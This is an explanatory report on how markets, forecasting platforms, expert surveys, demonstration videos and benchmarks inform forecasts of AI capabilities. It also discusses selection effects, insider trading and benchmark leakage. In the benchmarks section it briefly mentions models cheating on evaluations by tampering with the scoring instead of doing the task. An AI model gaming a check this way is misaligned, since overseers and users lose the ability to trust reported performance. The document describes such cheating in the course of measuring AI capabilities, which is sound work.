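A deeper objection is that faster growth might not raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth takes several forms, including new products. Someone who expects AI to produce a treatment that adds twenty years of life might save *more* to afford it.

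The effect of AI expectations on interest rates also depends on who is expected to gain from AI. Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca give opposite results. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that richer households will control more of the AI labour, so households compete to build wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. The later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), assumes that households differ in how much they gain from AI. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Both models are reasonable, so it is hard to infer the probability of transformative AI from interest rates.

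### Bond yields around model releases

The level of interest rates has many causes, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at changes around particular dates. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how US government bond yields moved from six weeks before each release to six weeks after, then did the same for three weeks on each side. To test whether the movements could be chance, they made the same measurements around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

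Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. The fall began ten to fifteen trading days before a model's release and lasted for weeks. The early start makes sense because outside testers often get a model before the public does. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, a movement this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time in the three-week window and 13% of the time in the six-week window.

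Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by how the median Metaculus date for general AI moved around each one. It moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. The fall in yields came mostly from the 17 releases that looked like good news about progress, where the chance figures drop to under 1% and 4%. Yields showed no clear movement in either direction around the 13 disappointing ones.

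This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies. If the simplest model is taken literally, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the total is 1.5 or 2.9 points. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large, and it is hard to see why an impressive new AI model would make investors expect a poorer future.

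Other economists have proposed explanations in which investors expect *more* growth. Gains from AI might go mainly to wealthy people, who would save much of the money and buy bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests another explanation, that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US default hardly changed around the releases, which is some evidence against this second explanation. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) adds a further puzzle, which is that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

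The result keeps the same direction when any three releases are left out, and in each of the three calendar periods separately. However, Nvidia's share price showed no lasting reaction to the same releases. If a new model changes expectations enough to move the market for US government debt, one would expect it to move the chipmaker's share price too.

A forecaster can conclude from this that some investors probably pay attention to AI progress, but not how likely any particular ability is. Until economists agree on whether good news about AI should raise or lower yields, a change in yields has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for any such ability.

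Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use corporate spending instead. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and were due to spend about twice that in 2026. Spending that much would risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this implies high expectations for economic growth, with a lot of uncertainty. But the executives who approved this spending also made the claims a forecaster has already counted.

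### How an event contract becomes a probability

A typical event contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. These contracts trade on Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, and Kalshi, an exchange that US federal regulators supervise. A trader who thinks the event has a 60% chance of happening expects to gain on average by buying below 60 cents or selling above it. Trading stops when no one expects to gain from another trade, and people read the final price as the probability of the event.

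The price is an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money each trader has. If one trader has $9,000 and believes 30%, another has $1,000 and believes 80%, and both size their bets to make their money grow fastest over time, the price settles at 35 cents. The weighting helps if people who have been right before have more to bet with, but not if the richest trader got their money some other way.

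Waiting distorts the price of any contract with a distant deadline. Money tied up in a contract for five years could have earned something elsewhere. If that is 5% a year, a contract on a 50% event is worth

0.50 ÷ 1.05⁵ = 0.39

or 39 cents. It is tempting to correct for this by multiplying every long-dated price by 1.28, but that would often be wrong, because the other side of the bet loses interest too. A "no" contract on the same event is also worth 39 cents, while a "yes" and a "no" together always cost $1. Someone who believes 50% will therefore buy "yes" only below 39 cents and "no" only when "yes" costs more than 61. Anywhere in between, this person does nothing, and the price can sit there for months without anyone correcting it.

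For unlikely events, the effect mainly allows prices to stay too high. Suppose the true chance is 5%. A "no" contract is then worth 0.95 ÷ 1.28, or 74 cents, so a patient trader has no reason to bet against the event until "yes" costs more than 26 cents. An enthusiast could push the price of "yes" to 25 cents, and nobody would profit from pushing it back.

The same reasoning applies to the 44% on Solflare's contract for an OpenAI announcement before 2030. With three years to run, and if traders give up a return of 5% a year, a price of 44 cents would be compatible with any probability from 35% to 51%. The range narrows if the exchange pays interest. Kalshi began paying it on open positions in 2024, and Polymarket later introduced a similar payment for some long-dated contracts. If traders give up only 1% a year, the range is 42% to 45%.

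### Thin trading, long shots and wording

Those calculations assume that a contract has enough traders to set a sensible price, and many AI contracts have too few. If the best offer to buy is 38 cents and the best offer to sell is 50, a website may show the midpoint, 44%, even though no one has agreed to trade at 44 cents. A single order of a few hundred dollars could move the figure by several points. The forecaster should check both offers and the amount of money available at each before treating a price change as news.

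Buyers also tend to overpay for long shots, as they do at racetracks. In 2025, the economists Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that people who bought at under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. At that rate, events priced at 5 cents happen only about 2% of the time. Most of those contracts ran for a short time, so the interest buyers gave up while their money was tied up can't be the main reason for the losses. Low prices are therefore the least reliable, which is a problem for anyone using them to plan for an unlikely but dangerous AI ability.

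Market prices also depend on how a contract's wording is interpreted. In July 2025 a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit settled as "no", although several news outlets had called his outfit a suit. Traders had exchanged over $200 million on it. Polymarket leaves such disputes to a vote among holders of a digital token, who have a financial interest of their own. In March 2025 a contract on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States paid out as "yes" although the two countries hadn't signed one. A single large holder had cast about a quarter of the votes.

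The price of a contract on AGI could easily depend more on the contract's wording than on the technology. Suppose a contract pays $1 if OpenAI announces before 2030 that it has built AGI. A trader might think OpenAI has a 60% chance of building AGI by then, a two-in-three chance of announcing it if it succeeds, and a 10% chance of falsely announcing it if it fails. That trader would value the contract at 44 cents, and so would one who put the same three chances at 30%, 80% and 29%. After Brockman's remarks in September 2026, a false announcement doesn't seem far-fetched.

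### Insider trading on AI releases

Many AI contracts are about when a company will release a model, and hundreds of its employees may know the answer. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. The data company Unusual Whales had searched Polymarket's public records for suspicious bets on OpenAI's products and flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet about $309,000 on the right outcome.

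Google has had a similar problem. In December 2025, traders noticed an account that had won around $1 million on contracts about the year's most popular Google searches. The account had earlier made about $150,000 on the release of a Gemini model.

These records show which account made a bet but not who owns it. Thirteen new accounts could belong to one person, and a search for suspicious winners will also flag some people who were lucky or had read a public leak. OpenAI's dismissal of its employee is stronger evidence, because the company could check what that person knew.

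An insider's trade makes the price more accurate. If a launch contract stands at 50 cents and someone who knows the launch is tomorrow keeps buying, the price rises towards $1. This helps a forecaster who uses the price as evidence but doesn't trade.

People who trade against insiders lose money to them. In 1985, Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out how a dealer who can't tell insiders from other traders should set prices. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event with a 50% chance happens, insiders always trade in the right direction, and everyone else buys or sells at random. If one trader in ten is an insider, the dealer has to sell at 55 cents and buy at 45 to break even. If four in ten are insiders, those prices become 70 and 30 cents.

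An outsider might study the company's hiring, computing contracts and past schedule and conclude that the chance is 60%. This person would buy at 55 cents but not at 70. When outsiders like this leave the market, their research no longer affects the price, and the contract becomes a poor guide until an insider bets.

The loss is worse for questions about distant abilities, where insiders have little advantage and the price depends on outsiders' research. Outsiders may still avoid trading because they can't tell whether the person selling to them has seen an unreleased model.

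## Forecasting platforms, superforecasters and expert surveys

Forecasting platforms, tournaments and surveys collect probabilities from people who risk only their time and their reputation for accuracy, so they can include outsiders who won't trade against insiders. They also cover many questions that nobody trades, and several have run long enough that their forecasts can be graded.

Anyone can join Metaculus, choose which questions to answer and change a forecast when news arrives. Panel organisers choose the forecasters and ask them all the same questions, so the answers don't come only from people who found a question interesting. In a one-off survey, each person answers once and usually gets no reward for accuracy. In a market, by contrast, the traders with the most money have the most influence, and nobody profits from correcting a small error in a long-dated price.

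### How Metaculus turns many forecasts into one

Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast and ranks them from oldest to newest. The forecast in position n then gets a weight that grows with n:

weight ∝ e^√n

For a yes-or-no question, the site publishes the weighted median, which it calls the Community Prediction. For a date or a quantity, it averages the forecasters' probability curves using the same weights.

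This rule heavily favours recent forecasts. Among 100 forecasters, the newest 13 hold just over half the weight. On the question about the first general AI system, which has 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 or so hold half and the newest 100 hold about 70%. The published date therefore responds quickly to news, but it is closer to the opinion of a few dozen recent forecasters than to that of all 1,900.

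Metaculus has also calculated the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people who have forecast well in the past and then extremises the result, moving it away from 50%.

### Experiments comparing markets and polls

In 2017 the psychologist Pavel Atanasov and colleagues published an experiment on whether markets or polls forecast better. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 volunteers to either a play-money market or a poll in which people stated probabilities, alone or in teams. The volunteers forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons.

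Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the average. Metaculus makes much the same adjustments. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions, which is encouraging for forecasting years ahead.

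In 2019 Jason Dana, Atanasov and two colleagues reported a test in which traders in a prediction market had to state a probability before every trade. When the researchers used a good formula to combine these stated beliefs, the result was at least as accurate as the market price. A mixture of beliefs and prices was significantly more accurate than prices alone, which implies that the prices did not contain everything the traders knew.

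Atanasov's group later found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between markets and team polls, while small groups of top forecasters beat larger crowds under either system. Who takes part and how their answers are combined therefore seem to matter more than whether they trade. However, none of these experiments used real money or asked about distant technologies.

### The record of Metaculus on AI

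In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy. The questions looked between six months and more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, and Open Philanthropy (2023) scored the forecasts. The average logarithmic score was 0.701, where higher is better. On average, the forecasts did better than spreading probability evenly over the whole allowed range, which scores zero, but much worse than the site's average of 2.17 for all questions about dates and quantities.

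The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before anyone knew the answer, which is unusual on Metaculus. About 70% of the forecasts did better than spreading probability evenly across the possible answers. Good forecasts can have a rate this low, because even a perfect forecast for the total of two dice beats an even spread only two times in three.

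Forecasts on the 69 questions showed no overall bias, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Open Philanthropy cautions that some of the non-benchmark measures had little to do with AI progress. The list of top supercomputers, for example, consists mostly of machines that run scientific simulations. Still, adjusting every Metaculus forecast in the same direction would have made some of them worse.

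An earlier review, from July 2021, looked at the crowd's forecasts on 16 numerical AI questions a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answers had become obvious. Only two outcomes fell within the middle 50% of the crowd's range. If the crowd were well calibrated, about eight of the 16 would be expected to fall outside it, and if the questions were also independent, 14 or more would do so about 0.2% of the time. Eight outcomes showed faster progress than expected and eight showed slower progress. The crowd was overconfident but not biased in either direction, so its ranges only needed to be wider. One of the misses occurred because bitcoin mining had pushed up the price of graphics chips.

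The same review found that forecasters were somewhat optimistic on yes-or-no questions. The typical forecaster's probabilities implied that 17 or 18 of 41 developments would happen on time, but 11 did.

Critics described Metaculus's performance on yes-or-no AI questions as near chance, citing a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus replied that this figure covered only some of the questions. On all 64 that had resolved, the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182, both better than the 0.25 for always predicting 50%. For 88 questions about dates and quantities, Metaculus used a score that averages the Brier score over every possible question of the form "will the answer be below x?" The Community Prediction scored 0.096 on these, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly.

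This reply shows that the forecasts were better than guesswork, but always saying 50% is a very easy baseline to beat. A harder baseline is predicting from how often similar events have happened before. Asterisk reports that Metaculus beat that baseline by 0.88 points on 56 AI questions, and by 1.25 points across 1,373 questions on all subjects. The AI questions may have been harder. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on events whose true chance is between about 30% and 70%.

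### The expert surveys of 2016 and 2022

The 352 researchers who answered the 2016 survey on 32 AI milestones did surprisingly well at first. By 2023, Asterisk counted six milestones that had arrived before the experts' median date and six that were late. The experts correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023. They were badly wrong only about the video game Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure AI would master by then.

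Another count, in February 2023, found that ten of the milestones had been reached, compared with about nine implied by the experts' dates. The experts' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if all their waiting times had been 1.5 times longer (0.26) or 1.5 times shorter (0.29). Shuffling the dates among the milestones gave 0.31, so the experts also had some idea of which abilities would come first.

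The organisers repeated the survey in summer 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents. By the following year nine milestones had arrived, all before the new median dates. The experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five of the milestones, which the experts had expected to take four to ten years. They also predicted that AI would not be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a poker program had reached that standard in 2019.

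One explanation is that researchers tend to give similar waiting times no matter when they are asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved only three years later. A person who always says "about six years" for a moderately hard task would have scored well in 2016 and poorly in 2022. The 2016 survey's good score is therefore weak evidence that its respondents understood how fast AI was improving.

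The survey forecasts were least accurate on mathematics. In 2016, researchers gave even odds that AI would match the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, by 2051, and that it would prove publishable new theorems by 2066. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that as late as December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

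### Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 persuasion tournament

If AI researchers aren't good at forecasting, people with proven forecasting skill might do better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, tested both groups in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and explaining their reasoning to one another. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

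By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that then occurred:

| What happened | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
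| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Well-calibrated forecasters would average about 50% on a measure like this, because progress would be faster than they expected as often as it was slower. If the four results were independent, such forecasters would average as low as the superforecasters did about 0.1% of the time, and as low as the experts did about 4% of the time. The results aren't independent, because the same few language models drove all four, so the evidence is weaker than these figures imply. It still suggests that skill at forecasting elections and wars didn't help with forecasting AI.

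The superforecasters were sceptical about some technologies but too optimistic about others. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate.

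Neither group's typical member beat a program that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain, but there was still no sign that the median beat the trend line. For a question about next year's benchmark scores, a planner might do as well by extending the trend line as by asking a panel of superforecasters.

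The tournament's longer-range forecasts come from very few people. AI experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. Only five AI experts answered that question, so one changed answer could have moved their median considerably.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its expert panel, LEAP, in 2025. The three-year panel surveys AI scientists, economists and other specialists every month, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Many of the same people answer each time, so a shift in the average forecast is more likely to reflect people changing their minds than a change in who replied.

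In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant annual chance of about 6%. AI seems to have solved one about a year after the forecast.

The panel's short-range forecasts also became outdated quickly. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked what time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The best result then was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

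Todd, who is on the panel, scored several of its forecasts in October 2026. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most panellists expected less. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. The panel was more accurate about the wider economy, where most forecasters expected no large effects on growth or employment by now and none have appeared.

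The panel's best-known date for AGI, a median of 2050, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. On the same assumption, the panel gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 0.8 gives 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with an even chance is around 2058, about eight years later than the panel's median. The question resolves when more than half the panel agrees that AGI exists, so the panellists are partly forecasting their own opinions.

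That kind of question has already caused one mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of its members would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress since 2025 as "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. This was wrong because a panelist could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would not choose "rapid". The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

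### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025

A less carefully chosen group did better. Around the start of 2025 a group called AI Digest asked followers on social media and readers of its newsletter to predict the year's AI progress, and 421 people replied. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
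|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
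| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These volunteers expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 40% by the end of 2025. Months later, most of the institute's panel expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The volunteers had some help, since about two-thirds of them answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score to 24%, but the panel had also seen that result.

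The forecasters were less accurate about dangerous abilities. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. According to Epoch AI, many doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Some also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting an increase.

Forecasts can overshoot even in a fast year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Forecasters should therefore probably move the panel's slow benchmark forecasts earlier, but not as far as the boldest scenario.

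### Self-selection and copying

The volunteers' success in 2025 doesn't mean that they represent informed opinion. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years earlier than the median date in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers. People who read an AI newsletter and fill in a long survey about the coming year are likely to expect a lot to happen. This helped their accuracy in 2025 but would have hurt it if progress had stalled.

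Self-selection probably also explains why most of the predictions about 2025 in jessicata's list were too optimistic, while the panel's benchmark forecasts for about the same period were too cautious. A panel also includes people who expect little to change.

Copying is harder to detect. Suppose ten people research a question and reach a median of 30%, and then 90 others copy the published figure. The page now shows 100 forecasters in close agreement, but only the first ten contributed any information. The copies are also the newest forecasts, so they get the most weight. If three of the original ten later learn something that moves them to 60%, the published median won't change.

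This may partly explain why Open Philanthropy found no link between the number of forecasters and accuracy in the AI tournament. But each question in the tournament had 25 to 100 forecasters, and adding people to a group of that size usually makes little difference even if they all think independently.

When Metaculus compares AI forecasting programs with its paid professionals, it hides the professionals' forecasts from the programs to prevent copying, according to its *FutureEval spring results*. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, on live questions, a program with instructions tuned to match the Community Prediction earned only 2.76 points per question, while the version without that tuning earned 4.71.

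### Long-range questions and short-range skill

The forecasts that matter most for planning will take the longest to grade. The persuasion tournament's next set of questions won't resolve until 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. The questions that resolve early are an unrepresentative sample. By July 2021, seven of Metaculus' 41 questions about when an AI event would happen had resolved, and six of those events had come sooner than the crowd expected. This sample leaves out events that were running late, so it is weak evidence that the crowd was too cautious. Of the five events that the crowd had thought at least 75% likely by then, only two had happened, which suggests that, if anything, the crowd expected events too early.

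Long-range forecasts can't be graded yet, and forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions has given little indication of which ones to trust. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the most accurate forecasters favoured neither the high nor the low estimates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a similar result from the 2025 survey, in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later.

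Two people can agree that a benchmark score will double next year and still disagree about whether the benchmark measures anything required for general AI. If the score does double, both forecasts will have been accurate, but the result won't settle their disagreement.

Metaculus's professional forecasters beat teams of AI programs in each of four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the professionals' lead had almost disappeared, and by November *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) stated that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. These programs can produce a forecast on almost any subject cheaply and within minutes. However, nobody yet knows how much accuracy they lose on less common questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another.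 A planner needs that kind of estimate to turn a forecast about a benchmark into a forecast about a real ability.

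## Public demonstrations and benchmark scores

Many of the opinions that executives, traders and forecasters give about what AI will be able to do start from the same videos and test scores. A video or score records something a system has already done. How much it should change a forecast depends mostly on things the viewer can't see, such as how often the system failed before it succeeded on camera.

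### How many attempts came before the video

Suppose a company films a robot folding a shirt, and a forecaster wants to know whether the robot is reliable (folds nine shirts in ten) or erratic (folds one in five). If the company announces a single attempt beforehand and the robot succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance that the robot was reliable would move to 53%.

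Now suppose the company films 20 attempts in private and publishes the best one. The chance that the erratic robot succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.8²⁰ = 0.988

The reliable robot is almost certain to succeed at least once too, so the video barely separates them and the forecast stays at 20%.

| Attempts | Reliable robot succeeds at least once | Erratic robot succeeds at least once | Likelihood ratio |
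|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 2.8 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 67% | 1.5 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 98.8% | 1.01 |

A selected video is still good evidence that the task is possible. A robot that folds one shirt in a thousand has only a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, so the erratic robot is about 50 times as likely to produce the video. Sometimes a forecaster only needs to know that a task is possible. An AI that finds a proof once in a thousand attempts is valuable if a computer can check every attempt, but a self-driving taxi with that success rate would be useless.

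### Tesla's 2016 video and the Navlab drive

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a Model X driving itself through suburban streets and along a highway to the company's offices, where it parked. The opening caption said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, who by then ran Tesla's Autopilot software, testified about the filming in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, and Reuters reported his testimony in January 2023. He said Tesla had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, drivers had taken over during test runs, and one car had hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself. He also said Tesla wanted to show what it could build into the car, not what customers could use in 2016.

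A careful viewer could have guessed much of this by early 2017. Tesla told California's motor vehicle department that its test cars had driven 550 miles in 2016 and that people had taken control 182 times, or about once every three miles. If the takeovers came at random, about 4% of ten-mile trips would go without one. The 550 miles were enough for 55 such trips, so Tesla could expect about two without a takeover and could have filmed one of them for the video, even if the car failed on the other 96%.

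Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University reported their 1995 Navlab drive much more honestly, but it was still easy to misread. They rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a Pontiac minivan whose computer steered using a camera. They counted the computer's failures as well as its successes, and it steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. But they worked the accelerator and brake themselves, which makes this Level 1 on the SAE scale.

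The trip was strong evidence that a computer could keep a car in its lane on a highway, but almost no evidence that driverless cars were close. The van could have steered itself across America whether or not anyone was close to handling traffic lights, pedestrians and roadworks. Anyone who read 98.2% as "nearly finished" would have been wrong, since the public couldn't hail a driverless taxi for another 25 years.

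### Devin's freelance job

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition released a video of its AI coding agent, Devin, doing a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through the footage a few weeks later. He pointed out that Devin didn't deliver what the client had asked for, which was instructions for running a computer-vision model on a cloud server, and that some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written itself.

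In January 2025, three researchers at the AI lab Answer.AI published the results of a month spent testing Devin. Of the 20 tasks they gave it, three succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive. They couldn't find a pattern they could have used to predict which tasks would succeed.

Three out of 20 is 15%, although with so few tasks the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Alongside the video, Cognition had reported that Devin fixed 13.9% of the real software faults in a benchmark. At that rate, 20 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A forecaster who ignored the video and used the benchmark score would have predicted the researchers' results quite well. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so neither figure reflects what they can do now.

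### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, calls the route from a demonstration to a product a "march of nines". A system has one nine if it works 90% of the time, two if it works 99% of the time, and three if it works 99.9% of the time. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he estimated that each nine takes about the same work, and that Tesla had gained two or three of them in his five years there. He also remembered a perfect ride in one of Google's cars around 2014, six years before the service opened to the public in Phoenix.

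If each additional nine of reliability takes about two years, a system that works 90% of the time today would need about eight years to reach 99.999%. This is one engineer's rule of thumb from one company, and AI agents may well gain nines faster than cars did. But it explains why a long delay can follow a genuine and impressive demonstration.

Small failure rates also add up over a long task. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time.

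To confirm each extra nine, testers need about ten times as many trials. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n clean trials, testers can be 95% confident that

failure rate < 3/n

Twenty trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 trials without a failure.

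Showing that a system rarely causes disasters takes an enormous amount of testing. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

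That distance is enough only if nobody dies. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars must have passed the shorter distance during 2026. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. A company can therefore show quite early that its system rarely makes ordinary mistakes, but evidence about the worst mistakes arrives only after the system is in wide use.

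### What benchmarks add and how scores mislead

A benchmark gives a model's maker less control over what outsiders see. Every model gets the same tasks, the score includes the failures, and other people can repeat the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes giving a model six independent runs at each task, about 1,000 runs in all. Software and people then check the runs for cheating, such as tampering with the scoring instead of doing the task.

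A model's benchmark score can rise without its ability improving. If a model can solve half of a test's tasks, but 30% of the answers have leaked into its training data, it will score 65% instead of 50%. OpenAI stopped using the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified partly because of leaks. It also objected to ambiguous tasks and automatic checks that were too narrow. Tessl, a software company, quotes Bing Liu of Scale AI agreeing with these objections. Liu helped write a rival test, so he stood to gain from SWE-bench Verified's retirement, but the objections are sound.

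Developers can also tune a model to a test, sometimes without meaning to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's task set had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 were, and that the topic of each was public. A model that learned to do two more of those tasks would score 14 percentage points higher in that range.

Benchmark scores also depend on testing conditions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, notes that Astra used an adapter that kept its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models on OpenAI's chart were tested under less favourable conditions. This could be a fair test of Astra if the finished product works the same way, but the chart can't show how much of the improvement came from the model.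 The score a company chooses to publish can also be as unrepresentative as its best demonstration video. On Terminal Bench 4.0, which involves long, messy jobs at a computer's command line, Astra scored about 58%, only two points ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

Scores near 100% create a different problem, which researchers call saturation. According to Latent Space, Astra also reached 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath. Even a much better model could gain at most 2.4 points, so the test can measure little further progress.

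### METR's time horizons

METR designed the time horizon partly to get round saturation. It pays skilled professionals to do each task, takes an average of their successful times, and then fits a curve to each model's results:

log odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, α is higher for more capable models, and β is the drop in log odds each time the task doubles in length. The time horizon is the value of t at which the log odds are zero, which means a 50% chance of success. METR can keep adding longer tasks as models improve, so the scale has no ceiling.

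In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. After a year at that rate, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. At the seven-month doubling time of METR's original plot, it would reach only 89 hours.

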